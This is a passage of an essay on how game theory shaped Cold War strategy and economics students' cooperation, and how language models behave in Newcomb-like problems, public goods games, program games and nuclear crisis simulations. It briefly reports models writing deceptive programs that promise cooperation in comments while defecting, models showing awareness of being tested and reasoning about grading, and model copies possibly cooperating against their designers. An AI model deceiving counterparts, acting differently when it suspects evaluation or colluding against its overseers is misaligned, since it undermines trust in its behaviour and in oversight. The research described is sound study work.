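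Superrationality could in theory work here without a promise. If the other company makes the same choice with probability *r*, slowing down is worth 0.2 + 0.3*r* and speeding up 0.8 − 0.8*r*, even if the winner shares nothing. Slowing down is better when *r* exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. This threshold is lower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because racing together is so disastrous. But companies that watch each other closely may already know most of what they could learn about each other from their own choices. The essay also suggests that outsiders could force both companies to slow down, for instance by regulation, which wouldn't depend on how the companies reason about each other.

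## What people have done with game theory

During the Cold War, some of the people who developed strategic theory advised the American government. Since the 1980s, researchers have also tested whether students become less cooperative after learning economics, with its models of self-interested players. The Cold War is more relevant to the question because the stakes were catastrophic, but it is weaker evidence because nobody can rerun it without the theory. At best, historians can find out who advised whom and whether officials already favoured a policy for other reasons.

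### Weapons that survive a first strike

The best case that game theory has helped is the idea of stable deterrence. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that two countries able to destroy each other would both be too frightened to attack only if each side's weapons could survive a surprise attack. Many people in the 1950s had assumed that the ability to destroy each other was enough. Schelling worked out how, if the weapons couldn't survive, each side might attack only because it feared that the other was about to.

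Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if the enemy strikes first, and only 20 if it strikes first itself, because its attack destroys most of the weapons the enemy could use to retaliate. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *q*, it loses 100*q* on average by waiting, so striking is better if *q* is above 20%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so fear of attack makes each side more likely to attack, which gives the other side more reason to fear. If both sides move their weapons to submarines that nobody can find, a country that strikes first suffers heavy retaliation and loses, say, 90. Striking is then better only if *q* is above 90%.

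This reasoning implies, oddly, that a country should want its enemy's weapons to be hard to destroy and should worry about defences that protect cities, because those defences could make a first strike look survivable. Schelling and Morton Halperin built a programme on these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for, whether or not it reduced the number of weapons.

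Later policy often matched the theory. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two superpowers agreed to leave most of their cities undefended. But the theory may not have caused the treaty, because missile defences were also expensive and unreliable. The US Navy's Polaris missile submarines also fit the theory, but the programme began in 1956, before Wohlstetter's article or Schelling's books appeared. RAND analysts had, however, been warning about vulnerable bomber bases for several years by then.

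Schelling was one of several people who proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Another was Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor who campaigned for it without drawing on any theory. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Theory helps to explain why a hotline is useful, since two sides that both want to avoid war still have to convince each other that an accident is not an attack. But the crisis had already made the need for a hotline obvious to people who had never read any theory.

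### Preventive war

John von Neumann, who founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, advised the American military and favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. His obituary in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The American position in the late 1940s resembles Fearon's model of preventive war, in which a state attacks because its advantage is about to disappear. The United States was the only country with the bomb until August 1949 and could expect to lose its lead. But Fearon's model came half a century later, and the argument for attacking a rising enemy early is much older than game theory. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was not a game theorist, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the American monopoly lasted. Von Neumann had fiercely opposed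 communism since his youth in Hungary, so he might have held the same view even if he had never studied game theory.

Game theory may have lent some authority to the proposal for preventive war through von Neumann's reputation. But President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the Eisenhower administration ruled it out in its formal policy a few years later.

### Bombing as bargaining

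The charge that game theory contributed to the bombing of North Vietnam is more serious, because this time the government acted. Schelling had come to see military force as a form of bargaining. In his view, a country that can cause pain can demand something in return for stopping, so the damage it could still do matters more than the damage it has done. The journalist Fred Kaplan quotes him as writing that "war is always a bargaining process", and claims that President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964, while looking for ways to escalate military action against the North.

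The passages that Kaplan quotes come from *Arms and Influence*, which Schelling published in 1966, so officials in 1964 could not have taken the idea from the finished book. They could have got it from his earlier work or from Schelling himself. The most likely route is John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence whom Schelling advised on the war. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* links this advice especially to Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that started in March 1965. But it says the full extent of Schelling's involvement is unclear, and only presumes that his theories shaped what McNaughton expected from the campaign.

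The campaign did look like an attempt at bargaining. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2025), Johnson began it reluctantly and at first thought that gradually increasing attacks might break the North's morale and end its support for the insurgency in the South. The bombing came in phases, with pauses meant to give the North's leaders time to reconsider. An article from NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the expected result. As the bombs moved closer to Hanoi and Haiphong, the North's president, Ho Chi Minh, would see the danger to his country's few industries. As a rational man, he was bound to value them, so he would stop helping the insurgents, who would then wither away without supplies.

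The article calls all these assumptions seriously flawed. The planners had worked out what Ho should do if he valued factories more than winning the war, but they had little evidence that these were his payoffs. If conceding would hurt the target more than the bombing could, a rational target refuses, however clearly the bomber signals what will come next. Baumann makes the same point about extortion.

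Rolling Thunder lasted until 1968, and Clodfelter concludes in *Air Power and Limited War* that it contributed little towards Johnson's goal of an independent, stable and non-communist South Vietnam. Clodfelter partly blames the political limits Johnson placed on the bombing, and finds that the two American air campaigns of 1972 differed significantly from Rolling Thunder in how well they served political ends. A defender of coercive bargaining could therefore say that Johnson never tested the idea fairly, although the idea itself required some of the restraint, because a threat to bomb a factory gives no leverage once the factory has been destroyed. Apart from any theory, Johnson also restrained the bombing to avoid bringing China and the Soviet Union into the war.

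In a widely repeated account, McNaughton asked Schelling before the bombing began what the United States should demand from North Vietnam, how it would know that the North had complied, and what would stop the North from starting again once the bombing ended. They talked for over an hour without finding a good answer. Schelling's one piece of advice was that if the bombing hadn't worked within three weeks, it never would. If the account is accurate, the government ignored Schelling's advice even though it had supposedly adopted his concept.

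Some critics blame Schelling for much more. The sociologist Todd Gitlin recalled taking part in one of his experiments in the early 1960s. Gitlin and his opponent agreed to stop playing while both were ahead, and one of Schelling's assistants exclaimed that they were dividing up the world. Gitlin saw the episode as a parable about easing out of the Cold War. Schelling, he thought, had concluded from his other subjects that a tougher, zero-sum approach paid better, and this had led on to Rolling Thunder and millions of deaths. (In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss.)

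The politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) replied that Gitlin had misinterpreted Schelling's work and exaggerated his contribution to the war. Schelling's work supports the first claim. As early as 1958, he was arguing for a complete reorientation of game theory towards bargaining, where the two sides have interests in common, and Gitlin's truce is the kind of outcome that interested him. The second claim is harder to judge because it depends on conversations with McNaughton that left few traces. Schelling gave up his role as a government adviser in 1970.

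The evidence suggests that the theory gave officials a vocabulary for gradual escalation, and perhaps some confidence in it, when they already wanted to do more against North Vietnam without starting a larger war. It doesn't show that they would have left the North alone if Schelling had never written about coercion.

### The alert of October 1969

In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri treat the alert as a test of his "madman theory". Nixon meant it to show leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever it took to end the war in Vietnam. A threat of nuclear war over Vietnam was hard to believe from a sensible president, so he hoped to seem irrational.

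The idea is close to Schelling's view that being fully rational and in control is not always an advantage. It may also have reached the White House through Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on decision theory. In 1959 he lectured on the political uses of madness, and he repeated some of the lectures at a Harvard seminar run by Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser by 1969. But lectures given ten years earlier are weak evidence of influence, and Nixon had a simpler example to follow. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon believed that Eisenhower had ended the Korean War by letting the communists know he might use nuclear weapons.

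The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians could not definitively explain the alert's purpose, even with full access to the classified record. Earlier scholars had inferred its purpose from a selection of declassified documents. At the time, even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, did not know what the alert was meant to achieve.

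This secrecy affected the signal. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how military commanders fought against some of the president's orders, ignored or manipulated others, and often carried them out only in part. They carried out some orders more vigorously than others, depending on what suited their own organisations. The activity that Soviet intelligence could observe therefore reflected both Nixon's message and the commanders' convenience. A player in Chicken can send a clear signal by throwing away the steering wheel, but a president has to rely on thousands of people who may not know what the signal means. The war continued for years, so there is little sign that the alert achieved its supposed aim, and it added some risk of an accident or misunderstanding between nuclear powers.

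### Rapoport's objection

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, thought that strategic theory did harm mainly through how it trained people to think. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategists took a country's goals as given, attached numbers to outcomes and probabilities that nobody could really know, and then treated the choice as a technical problem. They stopped asking whether the goals were worth pursuing, or whether anyone had the right to risk so many lives for them. Their assumptions could also be self-fulfilling, since a country that always plans for a hostile opponent gives that opponent reasons to be hostile.

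Rapoport ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma for years, and around 1980 he entered the winning program, Tit for Tat, in a computer tournament for the repeated version of the game. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Rapoport did not oppose game theory, but he thought that games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, properly understood, showed the limits of strategic calculation.

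Wohlstetter answered critics of this kind by arguing that game theory had played only a small part in strategic studies. RAND's work on bomber bases was mostly about distances, costs and the effects of bombs. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the mathematics, but it doesn't answer Rapoport, who objected to a style of reasoning that people can adopt without solving a single game. The assumption about Ho Chi Minh's factories is a good example of what worried him. The planners assumed that Ho valued industry above victory because their plan depended on it. The stronger defence is that the same style of reasoning led Schelling and Halperin to look for interests that enemies share, at a time when many people saw only a contest.

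### Economics students and free riding

Research on teaching has comparison groups, which the Cold War lacks. Most of it is about economics courses in general, which cover the assumption that people are self-interested and often some game theory.

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, gave people tokens to divide between a private account and a group account. In the basic version, each of 80 group members had 225 tokens. A token in the private account earned its owner 1 cent. A token in the group account earned an average of 2.2 cents, split equally among the whole group, so the contributor got back less than 0.03 cents. The group earned the most if all the tokens went into the group account, but each person earned more by keeping their own tokens in the private account.

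High-school students put in 42% of their tokens. Marwell and Ames also asked a panel of experts, nearly all economists, what people would do in a slightly different version of the game. The experts' average guess was about 20%, but the students in that version gave 51%. Graduate students in economics gave 20%, compared with an average of 49% for everybody else, so the experts' guess was accurate only for people with training like their own. More than a third of the economics students either refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave answers too complicated to classify.

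The comparison was rough. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) point out in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* that the other subjects were high-school students and undergraduates, half of them female, while economics graduate students are older and mostly male.

The stakes were also small. When Marwell and Ames multiplied them by five, so that a high-school student could earn up to $33.25, contributions fell to between 28% and 35%. Since even this modest change may have affected behaviour, experiments like this are a poor guide to how people act when a mistake could kill millions.

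Frank and colleagues ran their own experiment with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose privately how to play against each of the other two. A random sum added to each payment kept them from working out what their partners had done. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the conditions of the experiment, the gap was still about 17 percentage points.

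Promises nearly eliminated the difference between economics majors and other students. In one version, students could promise each other to cooperate, knowing that nobody could enforce the promise. Economics majors then defected 28.6% of the time and others 25.9%. Without promises, the rates were 71.8% and 47.3%. With these payoffs, when two players have the same defection rate, each earns an average of $2 minus $1 times that rate. Two economics majors who could not make promises would therefore earn about $1.28 each, compared with $1.53 for two other students. In the standard theory an unenforceable promise is worthless, but promises raised cooperation more among economics majors, who had learned that theory, than among other students.

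Economics majors might defect only because they expect others to. To check this, Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they were certain their partner would cooperate. In an economics class, 58% said they would still defect, compared with 34% of students from other subjects.

None of this proves that studying economics makes people less cooperative, because less cooperative people may choose to study it. Frank and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that teaching has some effect. Among students outside economics, those in later years defected less often than those in earlier years (40.2% compared with 53.7%), but among economics majors the rates hardly differed (70.0% compared with 73.7%). They also asked first-year students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100 or report a billing error in their favour. Answers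 became less honest most often in an economics class whose teacher worked on game theory and stressed the Prisoner's Dilemma, less often in another economics class, and least often in an astronomy class.

### The lost letters

People's answers about a lost envelope may differ from what they do with a real one. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen therefore left 64 stamped, addressed and unsealed envelopes in university classrooms shortly before lessons, half of them in advanced economics classes. Each held ten $1 bills and a note saying that the money was to repay a loan. Students returned 18 of the 32 envelopes from economics classes (56%) and 10 of the 32 from other classes (31%). One envelope from the other classes came back empty.

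With so few letters, the difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Yezer and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether economics attracts more honest students or makes students more honest. Returning a letter also differs somewhat from cooperating in a dilemma, since the finder has no partner who might defect. But the experiment undermines the idea that economics students are generally less decent. When Yezer and colleagues repeated the honesty survey in four classes, they found only two changes significant even at the 10% level, and these went in opposite directions. They suggest that economics students may be more candid about their selfishness, and that many learn for the first time that a trade can benefit both sides.

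Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) conceded in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous, but still argued that training in economics makes people less likely to cooperate. They reasoned that the training encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, that those who hold this view expect others to defect, and that people who expect their partners to defect nearly always defect themselves.

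### Separating the students from the teaching

Later studies tested whether studying economics makes students more selfish or whether more selfish students choose economics. Frey and Meier (2003) looked at real contributions by students and found that business economics students were more selfish than average, but political economy students were not. They attributed the business students' selfishness to self-selection.

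Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who were taking either one of four intermediate microeconomics courses or a nutrition course. At the beginning and end of the term, the students played games for real money and guessed how others would play. The economics students started out slightly less generous, but the study found no discernible effect of studying economics on self-interest, whatever the content of the course. It also found no discernible effect on beliefs about other people's self-interest, which goes against the first step of the argument by Frank and colleagues. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, says that one study can't settle the matter and that a single course may be too short to change anyone much.

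Longer training might have a larger effect. In *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) compared 218 first-term and final-term students of business and of social work in Berlin, using games in which a player simply decides how much money to leave for someone else. First-term business students were about twice as likely to leave nothing as first-term social work students, and final-term business students about three times as likely. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and education contribute roughly equally. However, the first-term and final-term students were different people, and the data date from 2010. The paper also cites Chen and colleagues (2021), who used cut-offs in Chinese university admissions, where applicants just above and just below the line should be much alike. They found no difference between economics students and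 others.

Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2023) systematically reviewed 29 studies in *University students, economics education, and self-interest* and concluded that economics students are more self-interested, though most of the studies tested students only once. In *Self-selection or indoctrination in the study of (standard) economics*, they report that most researchers think self-selection is a better explanation than indoctrination, but that the findings are still inconclusive.

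### A short lesson in game theory

In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) tested instruction in game theory itself and assigned it at random, so selection can't explain the results. At Santa Clara University, 276 students played several games for money, read a short lesson, and then played the games again. One lesson explained how to play if everyone tries to maximise their own payment. Another described how people had actually played in experiments. A control lesson covered only how economists write games down.

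| | Self-interest lesson: before → after | Control lesson: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Average offer from $20 in the Ultimatum Game** | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 |
| **Lowest offer accepted** | $4.37 → $2.47 | $4.69 → $3.97 |
| **Share defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma** | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% |
| **Amount given away from $20 with no strings attached** | $4.89 → $3.11 | $5.07 → $4.72 |

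The effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma was marginally significant, and there was no clear effect in a four-player game about contributing to a shared fund. But students also gave away less money when the recipient had no say. The lesson had not discussed this case, and strategic reasoning is irrelevant to it. Ifcher and Zarghamee take this to indicate that the assumption of self-interest is enough to change behaviour. The lesson about how people really play had almost no effect, so it matters a good deal which part of game theory a teacher presents.

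Some students may have just done what they thought was expected of them. The lesson opened with a heading about "how to play" such games, and the students played again right after it. Ifcher and Zarghamee argue that students in an ordinary classroom feel similar pressure from their teachers, but the researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

The lesson did not raise proposers' average earnings in the Ultimatum Game. Responders accepted 82% of their offers before the lesson and only about 66% afterwards, so the proposers lost through refusals what they gained from lower offers. Their responders earned roughly half as much as those who faced proposers from the control group. The computer had matched proposers with responders at random, so many of these responders had not read that a rational player accepts any offer. Those who had read it were willing to take less. If all the responders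 had read the lesson, they would presumably have refused fewer offers, and the proposers would have kept more of the money.

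## How AI models reason and act in strategic tests

Researchers can run experiments like Ifcher and Zarghamee's on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and repeat them thousands of times at little cost. So far there is mixed evidence for the common hope that AI systems will avoid disastrous conflicts once they reason well enough about strategy. The best models make almost no mistakes on difficult questions about Newcomb's problem. But in some games more reasoning has made models less cooperative, and a little training can change which decision theory a model's answers favour.

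### What models know and what they favour

In December 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents will do. The current version, called DTBench, has 537 questions. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, says 407 of them have objectively correct answers and measure capability. Random guessing gets 40% of these right. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

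*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between models, gives examples of both capability and attitude questions. In a capability question, Alice is about to play the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and wonders whether to wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, she will take both boxes when she can see the million, so without the mask the predictor leaves the second box empty. With the mask, she will take only the second box, so the predictor fills it. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes either way and the mask is useless. A model can work this out without favouring either theory. An attitude question asks whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, on which the theories disagree.

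Models are close to the maximum score on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, got 98% of them right. Their index combines these questions with a test of whether models hold consistent views and a larger test of how well they judge arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, and the researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. An AI system choosing how to bargain with an unfamiliar rival would probably depend more on judging arguments than on solving puzzles with known answers.

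The online essay *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* summarises the 2024 study as finding that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. For the essay, seven current models gave their personal answers in early 2026, and all seven took one box. Those that answered a question about the smoking lesion also chose to smoke. This combination fits functional decision theory (FDT) better than EDT or CDT.

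This doesn't show that better reasoning leads to one-boxing. Models learn from text written by people, and much online writing about decision theory comes from sites such as LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey. (Among professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most common answer in a 2020 survey, at about 39%.) A model could give the answer it has seen most often without following the argument for it.

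A variation in the essay, which replaced the million dollars with 1,001 dollars, gives some reason to suspect this. DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, switched to taking both boxes, and the author took this as a sign that they hadn't been reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box now yields 0.99 × 1,001, or about 991 dollars, on average, and taking both yields 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001, or about 1,010 dollars. EDT and FDT then agree with CDT that the agent should take both. By this calculation, taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok did much the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one box, which none of the three theories supports at 99% accuracy.

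The author says that the wording may have strongly influenced the answers, and that the models' stated confidence changed between attempts. Even carefully written questions can give misleading results, as in a DTBench example from a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*. An AI assistant notices that a program will train another system to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which the scoring counts as agreement with CDT. But someone who rejects CDT could also think that the assistant has no duty to mention it. Such questions probably make a model look less sympathetic to EDT than it is.

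### Training that makes defection pay

Developers could also change a model's attitude without intending to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The model played 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, the one who slashes gets 2 and the other loses 1.

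Before training, Kimi went back and forth over this example at length and decided to hold, because its copy would presumably reach the same conclusion. In training, the model produced 16 answers for each version, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. Suppose eight answers hold and eight slash. An answer that holds averages −0.07 against seven others that hold and eight that slash. An answer that slashes averages 1.07 against eight that hold and seven others that slash. The gap is the same for any mixture of answers, so the training always favours slashing, even though a model that always holds would get 1 point against its copy and one that always slashes would get 0.

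The effect extended beyond the games to Kimi's stated views on decision theory. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 attempts.

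The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect as easily as possible, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on exact copies of the dilemma. Training in which many AI agents interact could create similar pressure. That pressure would probably be weaker and less consistent, but it would act over far more training. Developers might also be able to override it by training for the attitude they want. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about these influences because attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so an attitude that an early system acquires by accident could affect which agreements later systems accept.

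A shift towards causal decision theory (CDT) may not be bad in every respect. Copies of a model that follow CDT lose the gains from cooperating with each other, but they may also be less able to cooperate against their designers.

The new attitude also depended on how the question was worded. When researchers asked the trained model whether cooperating with a copy of itself is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. A model's answer to a single question about its decision theory is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in a negotiation described in different words.

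### Reasoning and free riding

The clearest evidence that more reasoning can reduce cooperation comes from public goods games, which work like Marwell and Ames's experiment with private and group accounts. Suppose four players start with 100 points each, and whatever they put into a common fund is doubled and split equally among all four. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes everything, but a player who keeps all 100 while the others contribute everything ends up with 250.

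In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a single-round, four-player game of this kind. They varied how many steps of reasoning the model wrote out before deciding, and ran 100 trials for each number of steps. The cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and didn't recover with more. With 15 steps, the model cooperated in 33% of trials. At that rate, four players in the 200-point example would average about 133 points. Asking the model to reconsider its decision also reduced cooperation.

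The model may have got better at the game, since keeping the points maximises a player's own payoff in a single round. This counts as better reasoning against strangers whose choices are unrelated to its own. But if all four players are copies of GPT-4o with the same instructions, an EDT agent would say that the model stopped reasoning too early, because the other players are likely to be going through the same steps.

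However, models designed to reason at length before answering earned less in total than traditional language models in a game where players could punish free riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, let players join an institution whose members could sanction one another. The reasoning models joined it less often and free-rode much more often than the traditional models, which almost never did so. Groups that made more use of the institution generally earned more.

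The models in the second study differ in many ways besides how much they reason, so something else in their training could explain the gap. Li and Shirado avoided this problem by changing only how much GPT-4o reasoned, but that model wasn't designed to reason at length. Both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, which far more capable ones have since replaced. They show that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but provide little evidence of how often it does so now.

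Telling models about their partners may help them cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate, as the theory of superrationality suggests. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models that answer at random would agree about 34% of the time.

This measure could make models look more alike than they are. Suppose researchers used all 537 questions in DTBench to compare two models that each get 98% of the capability questions right. The two must agree on at least 96% of those questions because both are competent. Even if they disagreed on every attitude question, including whether to cooperate with a copy, they would still match on about 73% of the whole set, just above the 71% threshold for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that mistook this match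 rate for the chance that its partner would make the same choice would cooperate, even though the partner's answers had just shown it would defect. As models improve, they can learn less about each other from the capability questions, and a useful signal would have to come from questions close to the decision at hand. A model could also imitate another's answers to exploit it.

### Writing programs and managing crises

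Language models can write code, so they can play program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had leading models play these games in pairs and in evolving populations of programs. They also tested whether models could predict what a given program would do. The models developed cooperative strategies, deceptive ones and ones that maximised their own payoff, and they adapted their programs over repeated games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think such games are a good setting for learning how to steer AI agents towards cooperation.

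The deceptive programs matter because theorems about program games usually assume that each side reads the other correctly. A language model that judges a program by reading it might be fooled by appearances, whereas FairBot can't be, because it cooperates only after finding a proof. For example, a player could write a comment promising cooperation above code that defects, or make the code so complicated that the reader gives up and trusts the comment. Skill at reading programs would protect a model from this, but would also help it write programs that fool weaker readers. It matters whether one side or both have this skill, as with Schelling's insight about commitment.

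Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), named after Schelling's book on coercion, has frontier models make the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. The earlier work on AI and nuclear strategy that Payne builds on, including his own, theorised about how AI systems would reason under such pressure but had no data on what they decide. Payne reports that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways.

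Strategic skill alone is not a reason to expect a model to avoid conflict. Two players in the demand game can end up in conflict even if neither has miscalculated. A model that reasons well about an opponent's fears can use that understanding to reassure the opponent or to threaten it more effectively. Testing whether better strategists are safer would require comparing how crises end when stronger and weaker models play them, not just how well the models argue.

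Research that Payne builds on raises another concern. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed people about nuclear threats and found that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave humans less control. This is Schelling's paradox that binding oneself can strengthen one's position. In 1969 Nixon's commanders followed some of his orders and ignored others, which made the signal he wanted to send less clear. An automated system would presumably follow all such orders exactly, making the signal clearer, but no commander could quietly leave out the dangerous parts. James Johnson (2023) argued that AI could also undermine deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and making the reasoning behind them harder for the other side to understand.

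An AI model in a simulated crisis may realise it is being tested, a weakness shared by most tests of AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "concerning hints" of such awareness, and a tendency for the model to reason about how its output will be graded. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching. It is hard to say whether such awareness would make a model more or less aggressive in a war game. The model might use nuclear weapons more freely than it would in reality because it suspects nobody will die, or it might act peacefully because it expects the graders to prefer that.

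Low stakes cause a similar problem in the simpler games, as they did in Marwell and Ames's experiment. A language model playing for points loses nothing when it defects, and the experimenter can start again. The tests are more useful for finding particular mistakes, such as Grok's answer in the 1,001-dollar version of Newcomb's problem or the misreading of a program, than for estimating how often AI systems would start a war.

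### Looking for hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk is planning tests of this narrower kind for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. The tests would check whether models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs. For example, an AI system in a commitment race might bind its successor to demand 60% of some resource before it can see whether a rival has done the same. A model would fail if it recommended such a commitment without first looking into safer alternatives, when it had the time and means to do so. The tests would include cases where a user asks for the commitment.

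Other tests would check whether models can recognise an SPI from a definition, and whether they suggest one when it would clearly help. A model could also fail by refusing an SPI because it misunderstood the other side's incentives, or by treating a question as settled when experts still dispute it. The Center plans to start with ordinary conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and later use more realistic settings, including Project Kahn, Payne's crisis simulation.

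In the Center's experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. The Center calls this evidence anecdotal, but the evidence fits the results of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, where models did much better on puzzles with definite answers than on judging arguments. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from the behaviour of current ones.

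The Center wants to look for unambiguous reasoning mistakes and leave a model's broader bargaining style alone, to avoid making models so wary that they delay the commitments SPIs require.

### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build one kind of SPI into language models. They wanted the models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a real threat that costs the threatener the same amount.

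The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him, while in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers asked for 20 responses to each version. If a model originally gave in to the threat of rumours 12 times out of 20, a successful surrogate goal would make it give in to the threat to burn money about 12 times out of 20.

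Before running this test, Oesterheld and colleagues had to change how the models behaved. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas, and did so at the same rate as for real ones. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are rare in the text models learn from. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the other person usually has a reason to mind. The researchers added instructions to correct both problems, so the models' starting behaviour was partly a result of those instructions. A model that gives in to anything phrased as a threat would be easy to extort, even for someone who doesn't know its real goals.

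The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples, to respond to surrogate threats as it usually responded to ordinary ones. The remaining two methods split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote the surrogate threat as an ordinary one, with extra training for this step in one method but not in the other. In the third, it responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

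The separation is meant to limit the model's reasoning about the threat. A model that recognizes that the threat is only to burn money may also infer that carrying it out wouldn't hurt its user, and so refuse more often. The threatener, like Alice, would then have reason to go back to the original threat.

| | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour where money burns without a threat |
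|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Three separate steps** | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios that check for side effects. For instance, a model with a surrogate goal shouldn't waste its user's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method did best here, because a model that detects no surrogate threat responds as usual. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus also did much worse on standard ability tests, mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4 was similarly capable but unaffected, so general ability didn't determine which models could take on the goal without side effects.

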